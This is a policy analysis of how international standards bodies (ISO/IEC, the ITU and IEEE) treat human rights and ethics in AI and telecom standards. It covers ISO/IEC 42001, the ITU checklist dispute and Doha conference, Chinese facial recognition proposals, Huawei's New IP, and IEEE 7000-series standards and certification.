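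The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors, objects to this formula in *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit* (2025). It complains that existing AI standards defer to whatever rights protection local law provides, when they could refer to international human rights norms. It adds that drafters often cover only a few rights, or substitute related terms such as "ethics", "safety" or "trust". It doesn't name ISO/IEC 42001, but its description largely fits that standard.

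The standard mentions human rights in its guidance on impact assessment. Under that guidance, an organisation should consider whether a system affects "universal human rights", and human rights come last in a list of areas that an assessment can cover. The two lists of objectives that an organisation might adopt include fairness, accountability, transparency, privacy, safety and security, but not human rights. The introduction groups several of these objectives under "trustworthiness". ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to know about law and bias, but not about human rights.

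The substitution matters because a right gives its holder a claim. An older applicant with a right to equal treatment has a claim against the employer, whatever the employer's objectives are. Under ISO/IEC 42001, fairness is an objective that the organisation may select and must then define. "Trust" is weaker still, since people can trust a system that treats them badly. Safety is a less convincing example of dilution because the standard describes it fairly concretely, in terms of danger to human life, health, property and the environment. Someone still has to decide how much danger is too much.

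ISO can include value commitments in a standard, as it did in ISO 26000 with the principle of respect for international norms of behaviour. But ISO 26000 only offers guidance, while ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements that organisations can be certified against. This difference suggests that ISO accepts international norms more readily when they are not binding.

The experts themselves are part of the difficulty. The ITU secretariat's *Comparative study* (2025), which drew on interviews with staff of several standards bodies, reports that experts at ISO tend to see discussion of human rights as "too political", and that rights are hard to turn into technical requirements. Both can be true, and the technical difficulty gives experts a respectable reason to avoid a subject they consider too political. The hiring example suggests that this difficulty is sometimes overstated, because measuring the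 gap between two age groups takes only simple arithmetic, and the political part is agreeing on how large a gap to allow.

### The Seoul Statement

On 2 December 2025 ISO, IEC and the ITU issued a joint statement at an AI standards summit in Seoul. ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) gives the full text and counts about 270 participants from 49 countries. The three organisations made four commitments:

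1. to bring "socio-technical dimensions" into standards development, meaning the ways in which AI interacts with people, organisations, the environment and society,
2. to deepen the understanding of how international standards and human rights affect each other, "recognizing both their importance and universality",
3. to strengthen an inclusive community of different interests that develops and applies AI standards, and
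4. to improve cooperation between the public and private sectors on building AI skills and capacity.

Only the second commitment mentions human rights, and it is a commitment to understanding. The sentence explaining it goes a little further, saying that AI standards "should be developed considering human rights throughout the AI lifecycle". A committee could still consider a right and then write nothing about it. ISO's press release, *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025), uses stronger language, describing a vision of standards supporting AI systems that "uphold fundamental rights".

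The statement obliges SC 42 to do very little. It sets no deadline, adds no step to the approval of standards, and provides no way to check what a committee has considered. SC 42 could continue as before without clearly breaking a promise. But China had wanted a principle of "respect for difference" to override international norms in ISO 26000, and all three organisations endorse the opposite idea by using the word "universality". An expert whose colleagues call human rights too political for a technical committee can now cite ISO's position. The Global Network Initiative welcomed the statement as an important first step and said the task was now to turn it into concrete standards.

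The first follow-up came in January 2026, when the director of the ITU's standardisation bureau reported the statement to the advisory group that guides the ITU's standards work. The report reproduced the text and summarised the summit but proposed no procedural changes. ISO had already been considering checklists and pilot projects as ways to bring rights into the drafting of standards, and these would affect committees more directly than the statement does.

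### The case for a text that fits every legal system

A good argument for writing ISO/IEC 42001 this way is that countries disagree about which uses of AI to forbid, how to define discrimination, and how much error to tolerate. If SC 42 had written one country's answers into the standard, other countries could have voted against it or adopted it with changes. A process standard avoids this dispute by letting each country set its own limits by law. The same management system helps companies find those limits and stay within them. When a legislature tightens the law, companies' duties under the standard tighten too, without new negotiations at ISO.

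The variety of uses points in the same direction, as it did for ISO 14001. ISO/IEC 42001 is meant for health, defence, transport, finance, employment and energy, among other sectors. An error rate that would be trivial in a system that recommends music could be disastrous in one that reads cancer scans. (This is a reason to put limits in standards for particular uses, and not a reason to have no limits.)

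The record of adoption gives the argument some support. The Bureau of Indian Standards accepted the text "without deviations" in 2024. In March 2026 the European standards bodies approved it without modification, and their rules obliged the national bodies of 34 countries to adopt it by September. Those countries include Türkiye, Serbia, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which are outside the EU and have their own laws on AI and discrimination. It's hard to imagine India and all 34 countries accepting a common list of prohibited uses.

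But adoption shows only that national bodies accept the text, which is easier when it commits them to so little. It doesn't show that people affected by AI are better off. The hiring company could hold the same certificate in a country with strict age discrimination law and in one with none, but an older applicant would have much less protection in the second. The Global Network Initiative concedes that such standards may work across jurisdictions, but objects that they don't give people the same rights.

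The defence is therefore strongest where a government has already set limits and can enforce them. The EU has set limits in its AI Act, yet it still asked its standards bodies for separate standards to support the Act. The Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights rather than an organisation's own objectives.

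## Human rights and facial recognition at the ITU

ITU members have so far not agreed on even a list of human rights questions for drafters to ask themselves when writing standards. Agreement should be easier at the ITU than at ISO, where experts who find human rights too political can leave the subject to governments. Only governments vote at the ITU, and most of them have signed human rights treaties. Chinese companies have also submitted proposals to the ITU on surveillance and network design that raised questions about rights, though the proposals were written in purely technical language.

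### From the metaverse to a survey

An assembly of member states meets every four years to direct the ITU's standards work. In New Delhi in October 2024, it negotiated a resolution on standards for the metaverse, meaning shared virtual worlds where people meet, work and shop. Some delegations wanted the text to refer to human rights, while the alternative wording was "ethical concerns". The human rights wording prevailed, making the resolution the assembly's first to use explicit human rights language.

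The wording matters because states have defined human rights in treaties and set up courts and committees to interpret them, whereas a drafter can decide alone what counts as an ethical concern. But the resolution covered only one technology and did not give study groups a procedure for taking rights into account.

The task of finding a procedure passed to the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group (TSAG), which oversees working methods between assemblies. In May 2025 TSAG considered a proposal for the director of the ITU's standardisation bureau to run a human rights work programme. TSAG asked the director only to continue working on the issue "within the existing budget and ITU mandate", according to ITU's *Report of the first meeting of the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group* (2025). The budget condition ruled out new money, and opponents used the mandate condition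 in their arguments in January 2026.

The bureau could still carry out two studies the proposal had suggested, a comparison with other standards bodies and a survey. In September 2025 it sent the survey to about 120 people: the chairs and vice-chairs of TSAG and the study groups, and the ITU staff who support them. It received 55 replies (ITU, 2025). Of those who replied, 84 per cent considered human rights at least moderately relevant to their group's work, and 56 per cent said their group took rights into account when developing standards. Only 33 per cent knew of any process or discussion for doing so. Most of the arrangements they described were informal, and those in the security group depended on which delegates happened to know the subject.

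The 84 per cent figure probably overstates support. People who care about human rights are more likely to answer a questionnaire about them, and 13 of the 55 respondents were ITU staff, who do not vote on standards. If all 55 answered this question, 84 per cent is 46 people, or 38 per cent of those the bureau asked. The figure for processes is more informative, because another 39 per cent weren't sure whether their group had one, and a procedure that the group's own leaders haven't noticed can't have much effect.

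Forty-two people also answered a question about what would help. The most popular choice, at 79 per cent, was examples of good practice from other standards bodies, followed by training and an AI tool for reviewing drafts, at 62 per cent each. Four in ten wanted a framework for assessing effects on human rights. Only 10 per cent, or about four people, chose accountability mechanisms. The study groups' leaders were willing to learn about rights, but hardly any asked for someone to check whether they had applied what they learned. The bureau also left accountability out of its own suggestions, which were guidance, training, webinars, an AI tool and a coordinator.

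The replies also show that ITU groups already protect people, though they usually don't describe this as human rights work. Respondents mentioned emergency telephone numbers, remote captioning, data protection, and limits on human exposure to electromagnetic fields. An exposure limit is a substantive value commitment, yet respondents described it as part of a study group's ordinary technical work. Treating it that way is easier because the subject is health and engineers can measure the exposure.

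### The checklist

The bureau's comparative study described a modest procedure that could serve as a model. ITU staff learned in the autumn of 2025 that ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, was planning three checkpoints. Drafters would ask whether their work was likely to affect human rights when members approved a new project, when the draft was mature, and just before publication. If the answer was yes, ETSI would recommend that they consult someone with the right expertise before continuing. ETSI wanted the process to be short enough not to slow the technical work.

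In January 2026 the 27 member states of the EU, together with Georgia, Montenegro, Ukraine and the EU itself, proposed that the ITU develop a checklist of its own. No African, American, Arab or East Asian country was among the sponsors. TSAG passed the proposal to a working party. ITU's *(Draft) Report of the meeting of WP1/TSAG* (2026) records "a long discussion" in which some delegations supported the checklist and others raised objections:

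- Technical standardisation should stay strictly within the mandate of the ITU's standards sector, and human rights assessments are a matter for member states or other UN bodies.
- A checklist could bring political risks and demand extra resources.
- It might not fit the study groups' existing procedures, so their technical experts would have to help design it.
- Delegates did not know what the checklist would contain or how far it would reach. When someone suggested ETSI's as a blueprint, the reply was that ETSI's board had only just approved it and nobody had tested it.

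The official record does not name the delegations on either side of the argument.

The complaint about the checklist's content was fair, and the sponsors could address it by writing the questions down. The burden depends on the number of questions, and ETSI had planned for three or four concise checkpoints. The objectors cannot have opposed checklists in general, because in the same week the working party agreed to send every study group a different checklist, on running expert meetings efficiently.

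More detail won't answer the objection about the mandate, which has some merit. Telecommunications engineers have no special expertise in judging whether a government's interference with privacy is lawful. Delegates could also use the questions to embarrass a rival's companies, which may be what the objectors meant by political risks. But a checklist like ETSI's would only require drafters to notice a possible effect and find someone who understands it. If member states each do this on their own, they will often do it after the ITU has settled the design and manufacturers have started building to it.

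The stakes were also lower than the length of the discussion suggests. The checklist would have been a requirement on the standards body's own process, so a study group could have recorded a serious privacy risk and then published the standard unchanged.

The working party reached no agreement. Its chair invited the sponsors to bring concrete questions to the group on working methods, and noted that delegations could raise the matter with a higher body, such as the ITU Council or the Plenipotentiary Conference. By July 2026 the sponsors' side had more definite material to discuss. It had draft guidelines with 15 screening questions to identify which drafts need a closer look. The working methods group plans to meet online on 15 December 2026, and TSAG has tentatively set its next full meeting for February 2027.

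### The conference in Doha

The Plenipotentiary Conference, the ITU's highest decision-making body, meets every four years to set the organisation's strategy and revise the resolutions that guide its work. It could therefore have settled the argument about the mandate without TSAG's agreement when it met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026.

Its published results give no sign that it did so. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists the main priorities the member states agreed on. On AI, they want the ITU to promote "secure and interoperable use", to support international AI standards and best practices that make communications more efficient and resilient, and to help developing countries build skills. The list includes children's safety online and climate change but not human rights, so the member states were not avoiding every subject that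 involves a judgement about whom or what to protect.

Of the ITU's 194 member states, 179 attended the conference and 158 signed the Final Acts, which contain its decisions and resolutions. Only authorised ITU users can open the provisional text, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. Outsiders therefore cannot yet use the text to check whether the conference addressed human rights in standards, or whether and how it changed the ITU's resolution on AI.

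A resolution on AI had become contentious at the ITU. In 2022 Canada and the United States proposed the ITU's first in *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022). European states made their own proposal, and the conference in Bucharest combined the two into Resolution 214, the ITU's *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022). It called on the ITU to continue its AI work "within its mandate and core competencies", according to Global Partners Digital's *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary*. The conference also rejected new wording on gender and digital inclusion, and Denmark led a group of states in a joint statement about it.

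Four years later the United States wanted to cut back the resolution it had helped to start. The ITU's public register of American submissions, *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), lists the US proposal with a posting date of 25 October. Anthony Rutkowski, a consultant, described it in *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*, a CircleID opinion piece in favour of keeping the resolution. The proposal would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", delete references to shared concerns, and prohibit ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. Rutkowski considered the five other proposals to amend the resolution modest. They came from the African, Arab and European regional groups, from Australia, and from China, India and Viet Nam jointly.

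Kim (김, 2026), a former ITU official, writes in the commentary *전쟁과 AI 시대의 국제전기통신연합* ("The ITU in the age of war and AI") that an American delegate in Doha opposed a larger role for the ITU in regulating and controlling AI. The published priorities are consistent with both the American position and the cautious wording of 2022, so they do not show who prevailed.

### How a database field can settle a question of values

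Drafters can also make a value choice without appearing to. In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported, citing leaked ITU documents, that ZTE, Dahua, China Telecom and other Chinese companies were proposing standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and the surveillance of cities and vehicles (*Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards*). The proposals described uses including police checks on people in public places and employers' checks on attendance.

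Proposals like these address ordinary engineering needs. Cameras and databases from different makers have to exchange records, so somebody must decide what a record contains. A list of use cases helps the drafters work out what the equipment has to do. But such clauses can also decide much more than that, as these invented examples show.

| Clause | What else it decides |
|---|---|
| "Each record shall include the person's ethnic group." | Every system that complies must sort faces by ethnicity. |
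| "Each record may include the person's ethnic group." | Suppliers choose, but police forces that want to search by ethnicity now have a common format for it. |
| "The system shall store images for at least 90 days." | Anyone who walks past a camera stays searchable for three months. |
| "Use case: an officer looks for a wanted person in a crowd." | The system must examine the face of everyone in the crowd, including people whom nobody suspects. |

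The consequences of an error also depend on the use case. Suppose a program wrongly reports a match for one person in every 1,000. If it is used to unlock a phone, a stranger who picks up the phone has a one in 1,000 chance of getting in. If it is used to find wanted people at a station with 100,000 passengers a day, it will point the police to about 100 innocent people daily. A committee that writes its requirements around the second use treats mass scanning as a normal use of the technology, perhaps without ever discussing whether the police should do it.

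The companies may have had no political aim. A supplier gains when an international standard describes what its products already do, and surveillance equipment was a large business for several of these firms. A standard doesn't require police to buy cameras, and a national law can forbid the use of a data field that the standard includes, but countries without such a law have less protection. The *Financial Times* noted that developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly adopt ITU standards as policy. A ministry that copies one into a tender may receive a system that records ethnicity even if it didn't want one.

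The ITU approved at least one of the proposals in June 2019, a standard written by ZTE and China Telecom for street lights that can carry video monitoring. Outsiders have little access to the working documents for the facial recognition proposals, so they can't establish who objected to which field or use, or what the objections changed. ITU staff describe this kind of limited access as a common problem among standards bodies. Respondents to the bureau's survey did say that human rights concerns about facial recognition had come up without any formal process, and the ITU reports that the security group revised at least one draft with potentially harmful language after experts commented on it.

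The checklist is meant for this kind of situation. A question at the start of a project would not have removed the field, but it would at least have prompted someone to ask why a record needs to include a person's ethnic group. As things stand, whoever proposes the field has the advantage in an argument about the mandate, because a database format is plainly technical and so within the ITU's remit, while some delegations would say that a question about its effect on human rights belongs elsewhere.

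### Huawei's New IP

A protocol for the whole internet can include a value choice in the same way. The Internet Protocol (IP) is the set of rules networks use to address and forward packets of data. In September 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology asked TSAG to start work on a successor, which Huawei called "New IP". Huawei argued that the existing protocol could not guarantee the short, predictable delays that remote surgery or holographic calls would need. It also wanted a network with built-in security that could more easily connect different kinds of systems, such as satellites and sensors.

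The security part involved the value choice. To forward a packet today, a router needs the destination address but not the sender's identity. Senders can forge their addresses, which makes it hard to stop an attacker from flooding a website with traffic. Academic researchers had already explored a remedy in which every sender has a verifiable identity and the victim of an attack can send a "shut-off" message that stops the traffic close to its source.

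The *Financial Times* reported in March 2020, in *Inside China's controversial mission to reinvent the internet*, that New IP would include a command that let a central point in the network cut off an address. Such a command is a defence if only the computer under attack can give it, but a network operator or ministry that could also give it could silence a newspaper. In the specification, the difference might be a single line about whose digital signature a router must accept. Huawei replied that it was developing New IP purely to meet technical needs and had not built any means of control into the design.

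Opponents could argue against New IP without proving what Huawei intended. The IETF, which maintains the existing protocol, replied in March 2020 that it saw no evidence that engineers couldn't meet the new needs by developing current protocols. RIPE NCC, which distributes internet addresses in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia, also objected. A government that feared censorship could therefore oppose New IP as duplicate work, without mentioning human rights in a technical meeting. The ITU's study groups did not agree to take up the work, and New IP did not become an ITU standard. Critics saw some of its ideas return in "IPv6+", which Huawei promoted later.

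The wider dispute about who should design the internet has continued. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) opposed proposals for "alternative network models" that risked centralising control over routing and addressing in the ITU. The Internet Society is a non-profit that supports the IETF, so it has a stake in which body writes internet protocols. According to CircleID, member states sent proposals to Doha on IP-based networks, the security of domain names and internet identifiers, but the ITU did not explain in its closing announcement what became of them.

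### What the states say they want

The EU is the most explicit supporter of human rights in technical standards. The Council of the European Union's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026) sets out 16 points that EU ministers approved in June 2026 for the conference in Doha. The points include support for communications standards "based on a human-centric and human rights-based approach", privacy-preserving technical standards, and ITU decisions consistent with frameworks such as the EU's AI Act, but they do not include the checklist.

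In the same points, the EU insists that the ITU keep to its mandate and avoid duplicating the work of others, and it opposes a new conference to renegotiate the treaty on international telecommunications. It wants to stop governments from using the ITU to take control of the internet away from bodies in which companies, engineers and civil society also have a say. But a delegation that dislikes the checklist can cite the EU's own insistence on the mandate as a reason to reject it.

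The United States also wants international standards to reflect its own values. In *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the White House complained that too many international AI efforts, at bodies including the ITU and ICANN, had promoted burdensome regulation or "cultural agendas that do not align with American values". It added that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The plan told the State and Commerce departments to use the US position in these bodies to argue for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence.

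The American position hardened in 2026. In New Delhi that February, Michael Kratsios, who advises the White House on technology, said that the United States "totally" rejected any global governance of AI, according to Common Dreams. The proposal to bar the ITU from supporting work on AI ethics fits that statement better than it fits the 2025 plan, since a body that may not discuss ethics can't easily promote American values. In its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), the United States also asked the conference to leave the ITU's constitution and convention unchanged, arguing that the current text was clear and flexible enough. CEPA's *Why the Next UN Tech Election Matters*, a commentary from an American think tank, warned before Doha that Washington would find itself "out of the conversation" if it reflexively rejected certain phrases.

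China favours more international work on AI standards and does not ask for those standards to exclude values. Its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (July 2025) calls for faster work through the ITU, ISO and IEC on technical standards for safety, industry and ethics, and for action against algorithmic bias. But its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) also says that suppliers of AI to other countries should respect those countries' sovereignty and obey their laws. Under that principle, a facial recognition system is acceptable wherever the local government permits it.

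Russia and China described their shared view of human rights in a joint statement in February 2022. They accept that human rights are universal, but believe that others should see them "through the prism of the real situation in every particular country". This resembles the "respect for difference" that China had wanted in ISO 26000, and it is hard to reconcile with a single list of questions for every standard. The two governments also rejected any limit on their right to regulate their national segments of the internet, and called for a greater ITU role in internet governance. Russia therefore wants a larger ITU with governments in charge, rather than one that confines itself to engineering.

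None of this shows which delegations objected to the checklist in January 2026. The United States, China and Russia could each have said that human rights assessments belong to member states, though for different reasons. The American government wants less international governance of AI, while China and Russia want international rules that leave each government to judge human rights within its own borders. None of the three has much reason to object to standards for security and interoperability, which the ITU announced from Doha.

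## The IEEE standards on ethics in system design

IEEE has gone further than ISO, IEC or the ITU in explicitly making ethics the subject of its standards. In April 2016 it launched a Global Initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems to write a statement of principles and suggest standards projects that would help engineers apply them. The principles commit designers to particular outcomes, such as respect for human rights. The initiative's best-known standard, IEEE 7000, sets out a process for identifying and ranking values, but the design team and the people it consults decide the ranking.

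### From principles to a process

IEEE released *Ethically Aligned Design* as a draft for public comment in December 2016 and published a first edition in 2019. Under the document's general principles, as summarised by NSPE, the American society of professional engineers, AI systems "shall" respect, promote and protect internationally recognised human rights. Their creators "shall" treat human well-being as a primary measure of success, and people should always be able to discover the basis of a system's decision.

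ISO/IEC 42001 contains no statement this direct. But the word "shall" is not binding here, because IEEE offers the document as "guidance for consideration" by governments, businesses and the public. An engineer also can't test a product against a duty to respect human rights without knowing which rights are at stake and what would count as a breach.

The standards projects were supposed to fill that gap. IEEE numbered them from P7000 upwards and soon had eleven under way. P7000 itself took five years and became IEEE 7000, because IEEE drops the P on publication. Sarah Spiekermann, a professor in Vienna who was the project's vice-chair, describes the work in Technology and Society, an IEEE magazine. She wrote the first draft in the summer of 2017, starting from her own textbook. Her approach drew on value sensitive design, an academic method in which designers find out what matters to the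 people a system will affect. It "seemed clear" to her from the start that the standard should do the same rather than adopt an existing list of values.

IEEE 7000 has no list of required values and ISO 26000 has no requirements, but the reasons differ. By Spiekermann's account, nobody had to remove a list from IEEE 7000 to win over a hostile government. Individual experts voted on the standard, not governments. The working group had 34 members and answered more than a thousand comments over three ballots. In 2021, 77 experts voted on the text and 93 per cent approved it.

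### How IEEE 7000 works

A team begins by describing what the system will do and where, and by identifying the people it will affect. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™*, explain the steps that follow. A specialist called a Value Lead guides the team, and representatives of the affected people join it in answering three questions, each from a school of moral philosophy:

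- Utilitarianism: which values would the system promote or harm if people used it at scale?
- Virtue ethics: what would it do to the character of the people affected in the long run?
- Duty ethics: which personal principles at stake are so important to the team members that they want society to keep them?

Where the local culture has an ethical tradition of its own, the standard encourages a fourth question based on that tradition.

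In a case study of a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, students answering these questions listed 54 ways the platform could violate a value and 63 values it could promote. The team groups such answers into "core values", such as privacy, each with more specific qualities, such as informed consent. It then uses law and philosophy to fill the gaps, because few people name every element of privacy unprompted.

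Next, executives and representatives of the affected people rank the core values. The standard gives them seven criteria:

- The people affected agree that the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm.
- The organisation does not use people merely as a means to an end.
- Its leaders can accept responsibility for the ranking under their own personal principles.
- It respects its own ethical principles, if it has any.
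- It can commit to the ranking in its business mission.
- It preserves the environment as far as possible.
- It considers existing ethical guidelines.

Some of these criteria could stop a project, at least if the participants are candid. An app that secretly sold its users' medical records would be hard to justify under the rule against using people merely as a means. But three of the seven criteria refer the organisation to its leaders' principles, its own code and its business mission. The last criterion requires it only to "consider" what others have written.

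The team then turns each value into "ethical value requirements", which can apply to the product or to the organisation. For informed consent, it might require that users can easily agree to data processing after reading information that a layperson understands. It can also set its own measurable threshold for a requirement. The team then asks what could prevent the system from meeting each requirement and designs a control against each threat. For riskier systems, it also estimates how likely and how damaging each threat is, and documents the remaining risk.

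All of this goes into a Value Register, which links each core value by a numbered chain to the features that serve it. Someone who opens the register years later can find out why the team included or rejected a feature. IEEE 7000 requires more than ISO/IEC 42001, because a team must involve outsiders and trace what they care about into the product. But the standard does not specify the content of the product itself. According to its scope, reproduced in GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Standard Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design* (2021), IEEE 7000 gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for fairness or privacy.

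### Two shops that follow the same standard

Suppose two clothing chains each want a system that helps customers find a shop assistant. Both interview the same 20 customers. Twelve mostly want quick help, and eight mostly dislike the idea of being tracked around the shop. Chain A gives priority to the twelve, while Chain B gives priority to the eight because it thinks unwanted surveillance is worse than a wait.

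| Step | Chain A | Chain B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked value | Helpfulness | Privacy |
| Ethical value requirement | An assistant reaches the customer within 60 seconds | The shop holds no data on where customers walk |
| Main threat | Assistants can't find the customer | Phone signals reveal the customer's position |
| Control | An app tracks the customer's phone throughout the visit | The shop uses call buttons on the walls and no app |
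| Test | Average wait of 40 seconds: pass | No location data found: pass |

Chain A has built a tracking system and chain B has ruled one out, yet both can meet the seven criteria and complete their registers. Each has passed a test that the other would fail. The criteria don't determine whether eight objections outweigh twelve requests.

The law can narrow the difference. In the EU, chain A would need a legal basis for the tracking, such as consent, and would have to limit the data it keeps. Spiekermann and Winkler argue that considering laws and human rights treaties at the ranking stage might move privacy above helpfulness, or at least high enough for the system to comply. Where no such law exists, chain A only has to consider the guidelines.

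The example adapts a real exercise at Spiekermann's university, in which students analysed a tracking system for a fashion shop with older customers. One group, which had read a list of values that included privacy, named privacy the most important issue. Another group skipped the list, talked to customers at the shop, and concluded that helpfulness mattered most. The older customers cared less about privacy once they got something useful in return for their location.

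### The case for finding values locally

Spiekermann and Winkler use the exercise to argue that lists bias the people who read them. This is weak evidence, because the students who didn't read the list also visited the shop, and either difference between the groups could explain the result.

Their better argument is that lists of values are incomplete. In 2017, when an American user told Amazon's Alexa "I am so sad", it replied that it wished it had arms to cuddle them. The assistant from Yandex, a Russian company, replied that no one had said life was fun. The first answer expresses compassion and the second toughness, but neither value appears on the usual lists of AI principles, which favour transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. A team that worked only from such a list could miss the most important choice in the product. Spiekermann also distinguishes ethics from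 a fixed moral code. In her account, the standard helps developers make products compatible with the values of the communities that will use them, so the same procedure can be used in Moscow and in Seattle.

That is a good argument for asking people what they value but a weak one for having no minimum requirements, since a team could do the interviews and still be bound by a few rules it can't override by ranking other values higher. The firm also decides which people to consult, and ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international edition, refers to "selected stakeholders". A shop's customers might be content with tracking that would endanger a woman hiding from a violent husband, and she may not be among those interviewed. If most people in a community want cameras pointed at a minority, a procedure for identifying the community's values will include that preference.

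The firm's commercial plans also limit what the process can change. In a telemedicine case study, management had already fixed the business purpose and was less willing to alter it when the ethical analysis favoured a different one. UNICEF's Yoma platform was more open to change, and the chief technology officer estimated that the method would change 80 to 85 per cent of how one designs a system. Spiekermann conducted that interview herself, so the evidence comes from a sympathetic source, but it suggests that the process can be more than paperwork for an organisation that wants it to be.

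### Transparency levels and algorithmic bias

IEEE 7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems, comes closer to a performance requirement. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft that they helped to write. It sets separate scales, from 0 to 5, for five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For a robot, the levels for accident investigators are roughly these:

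| Level | What the investigators get |
|---|---|
| 1 | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during the accident |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | The same log in a recognised format, with the robot's high-level decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

A tester can check whether each feature is present. The drafters set the higher levels beyond what most robots could do, so that the standard would push designers to improve. At level 3 for users, for instance, the robot can answer "Why did you just do that?"

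But the minimum is very low. Under the draft, a system complied if it reached level 1 for just one of the five groups, and level 1 for users required a manual explaining how the robot behaves. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to call a system "compliant" and want its level reported for each group. They recommend an ethical risk assessment to decide which levels a product needs. In their example, the maker of a hospital cleaning robot chooses level 3 for accident investigators and explains that levels 4 and 5 are unnecessary because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn.

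IEEE has since published the standard, as *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) finds the scheme broad but fairly limited on explanations, and proposes a more detailed one. Even so, the levels are useful to anyone who can require them. A hospital could write "level 4 for accident investigators" into a tender, and suppliers would know what to build. They still would not know how safe the robot has to be, since a robot can log its actions well and still be dangerous.

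The bias standard moved in the other direction during drafting. AI Standards Hub's *Algorithmic Bias Considerations* preserves the 2017 scope, which aimed to help users certify how they had worked to "address and eliminate" negative bias. That scope defined negative bias partly by reference to laws that protect characteristics such as race and gender. IEEE (2025) published the finished standard, IEEE 7003-2024, in January 2025. Its abstract describes methods to help users "address issues of bias", and covers the choice of test data, the limits within which an algorithm should operate, and ways to stop users from misreading its results. The abstract mentions neither protected characteristics nor eliminating bias.

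The drafters had a sensible reason for part of this change. IEEE's *The Bias Against Bias* gives the example of a shop that offers credit cards and wants its algorithm to be biased against people who can't repay. Removing every bias would mean deciding at random. Ansgar Koene, a former chair of the working group, suggests that a bias is probably unwanted if the difference in results doesn't come from differences relevant to the task. The hiring model that rejected qualified older applicants more often than younger ones would probably fail this test.

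But the draft standard left the organisation to decide what was relevant to the task. The organisation would draw up a "bias profile" of the system and the people affected, then judge whether to fix the algorithm, stop using it or carry on.

### What CertifAIEd certifies, and who uses the standards

IEEE also sells a certification called CertifAIEd, whose criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The developer and IEEE's experts agree on the scope, then draw up a risk profile that determines which criteria apply. The developer collects evidence and submits a document called a Case for Ethics, which an IEEE certifier reviews independently before issuing a certificate and a mark.

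The mark certifies a product, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate cannot do, but it is less clear what the mark attests. On its main page, IEEE says the programme assesses the "ethicality" of an application, while its European office says it assesses "ethics governance" during design and implementation, which is narrower. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) had listed the difficulty of measuring a system's ethicality among the challenges for its method. It is safer for buyers to rely on the narrower description.

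IEEE also offers a cheaper "assessed with" logo, for which a licensed individual does a basic review. It charges companies $499 a year to list a product assessed this way and $2,999 to upgrade to full certification. IEEE states that the basic review does not meet the requirements for full certification, but a customer who sees the two similar logos may not know that.

Vienna was the first city to earn the full CertifAIEd mark, and IEEE promotes it as a success. The other evidence of uptake is mostly case studies and catalogue entries. A NATO register lists IEEE 7000, the *IEEE Standard Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design* (2021). The listing helps the alliance's staff find the standard but doesn't show that they require it. IEEE advertises CertifAIEd as preparation for the EU's AI Act, but a company that holds the mark must still satisfy the Act itself. This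 evidence doesn't show how many firms follow IEEE 7000 or how many regulators rely on it.

In November 2022 ISO and IEC adopted IEEE 7000 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, using a fast-track procedure for standards from partner organisations. Their software and systems engineering committee was responsible for it, not SC 42. BSI, Britain's national body, issued the text the following May as *Systems and software engineering* (2023). ISO and IEC were thus willing to publish a standard with "ethical concerns" in its title. It probably helped that the standard requires a company to consult people about their values but not to accept any particular value.

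### The restriction on Huawei staff

Even without a vote, a government can affect who takes part in IEEE's activities. On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department added Huawei and 68 affiliates to its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. The restrictions cover technical information as well as goods, and sharing that information by e-mail or in conversation can count as an export. As a New York corporation, IEEE must follow these rules, and breaking them can lead to large fines or prison. On 22 May it issued guidance that barred Huawei's employees from certain aspects of peer review and editing (Harris, 2019, *IEEE lifts ban on Huawei researchers*).

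Chinese academics reacted angrily. The China Computer Federation said it would suspend cooperation with IEEE's publications division, according to siliconindia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers*. IEEE asked the Commerce Department for clarification, learned that the export controls did not apply to its publishing, and on 2 June lifted the restriction. It called science and technology "a global activity" in a statement quoted in Converge Digest's *IEEE lifts peer review restrictions on Huawei* (2019). The president's letter to members, *A message from the IEEE President* (Moura, 2019), also circulated in the working group that writes the Wi-Fi standards.

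IEEE was still subject to American law after the reversal. The replacement guidance from IEEE (2019) let Huawei's staff join e-mail lists for technical discussion only if the lists were open or had a public archive. Export rules exempt information that anyone can get, so IEEE could keep Huawei's engineers involved as long as it worked in public. This exemption would be much harder to apply to a closed meeting about the safety of an unreleased AI model.

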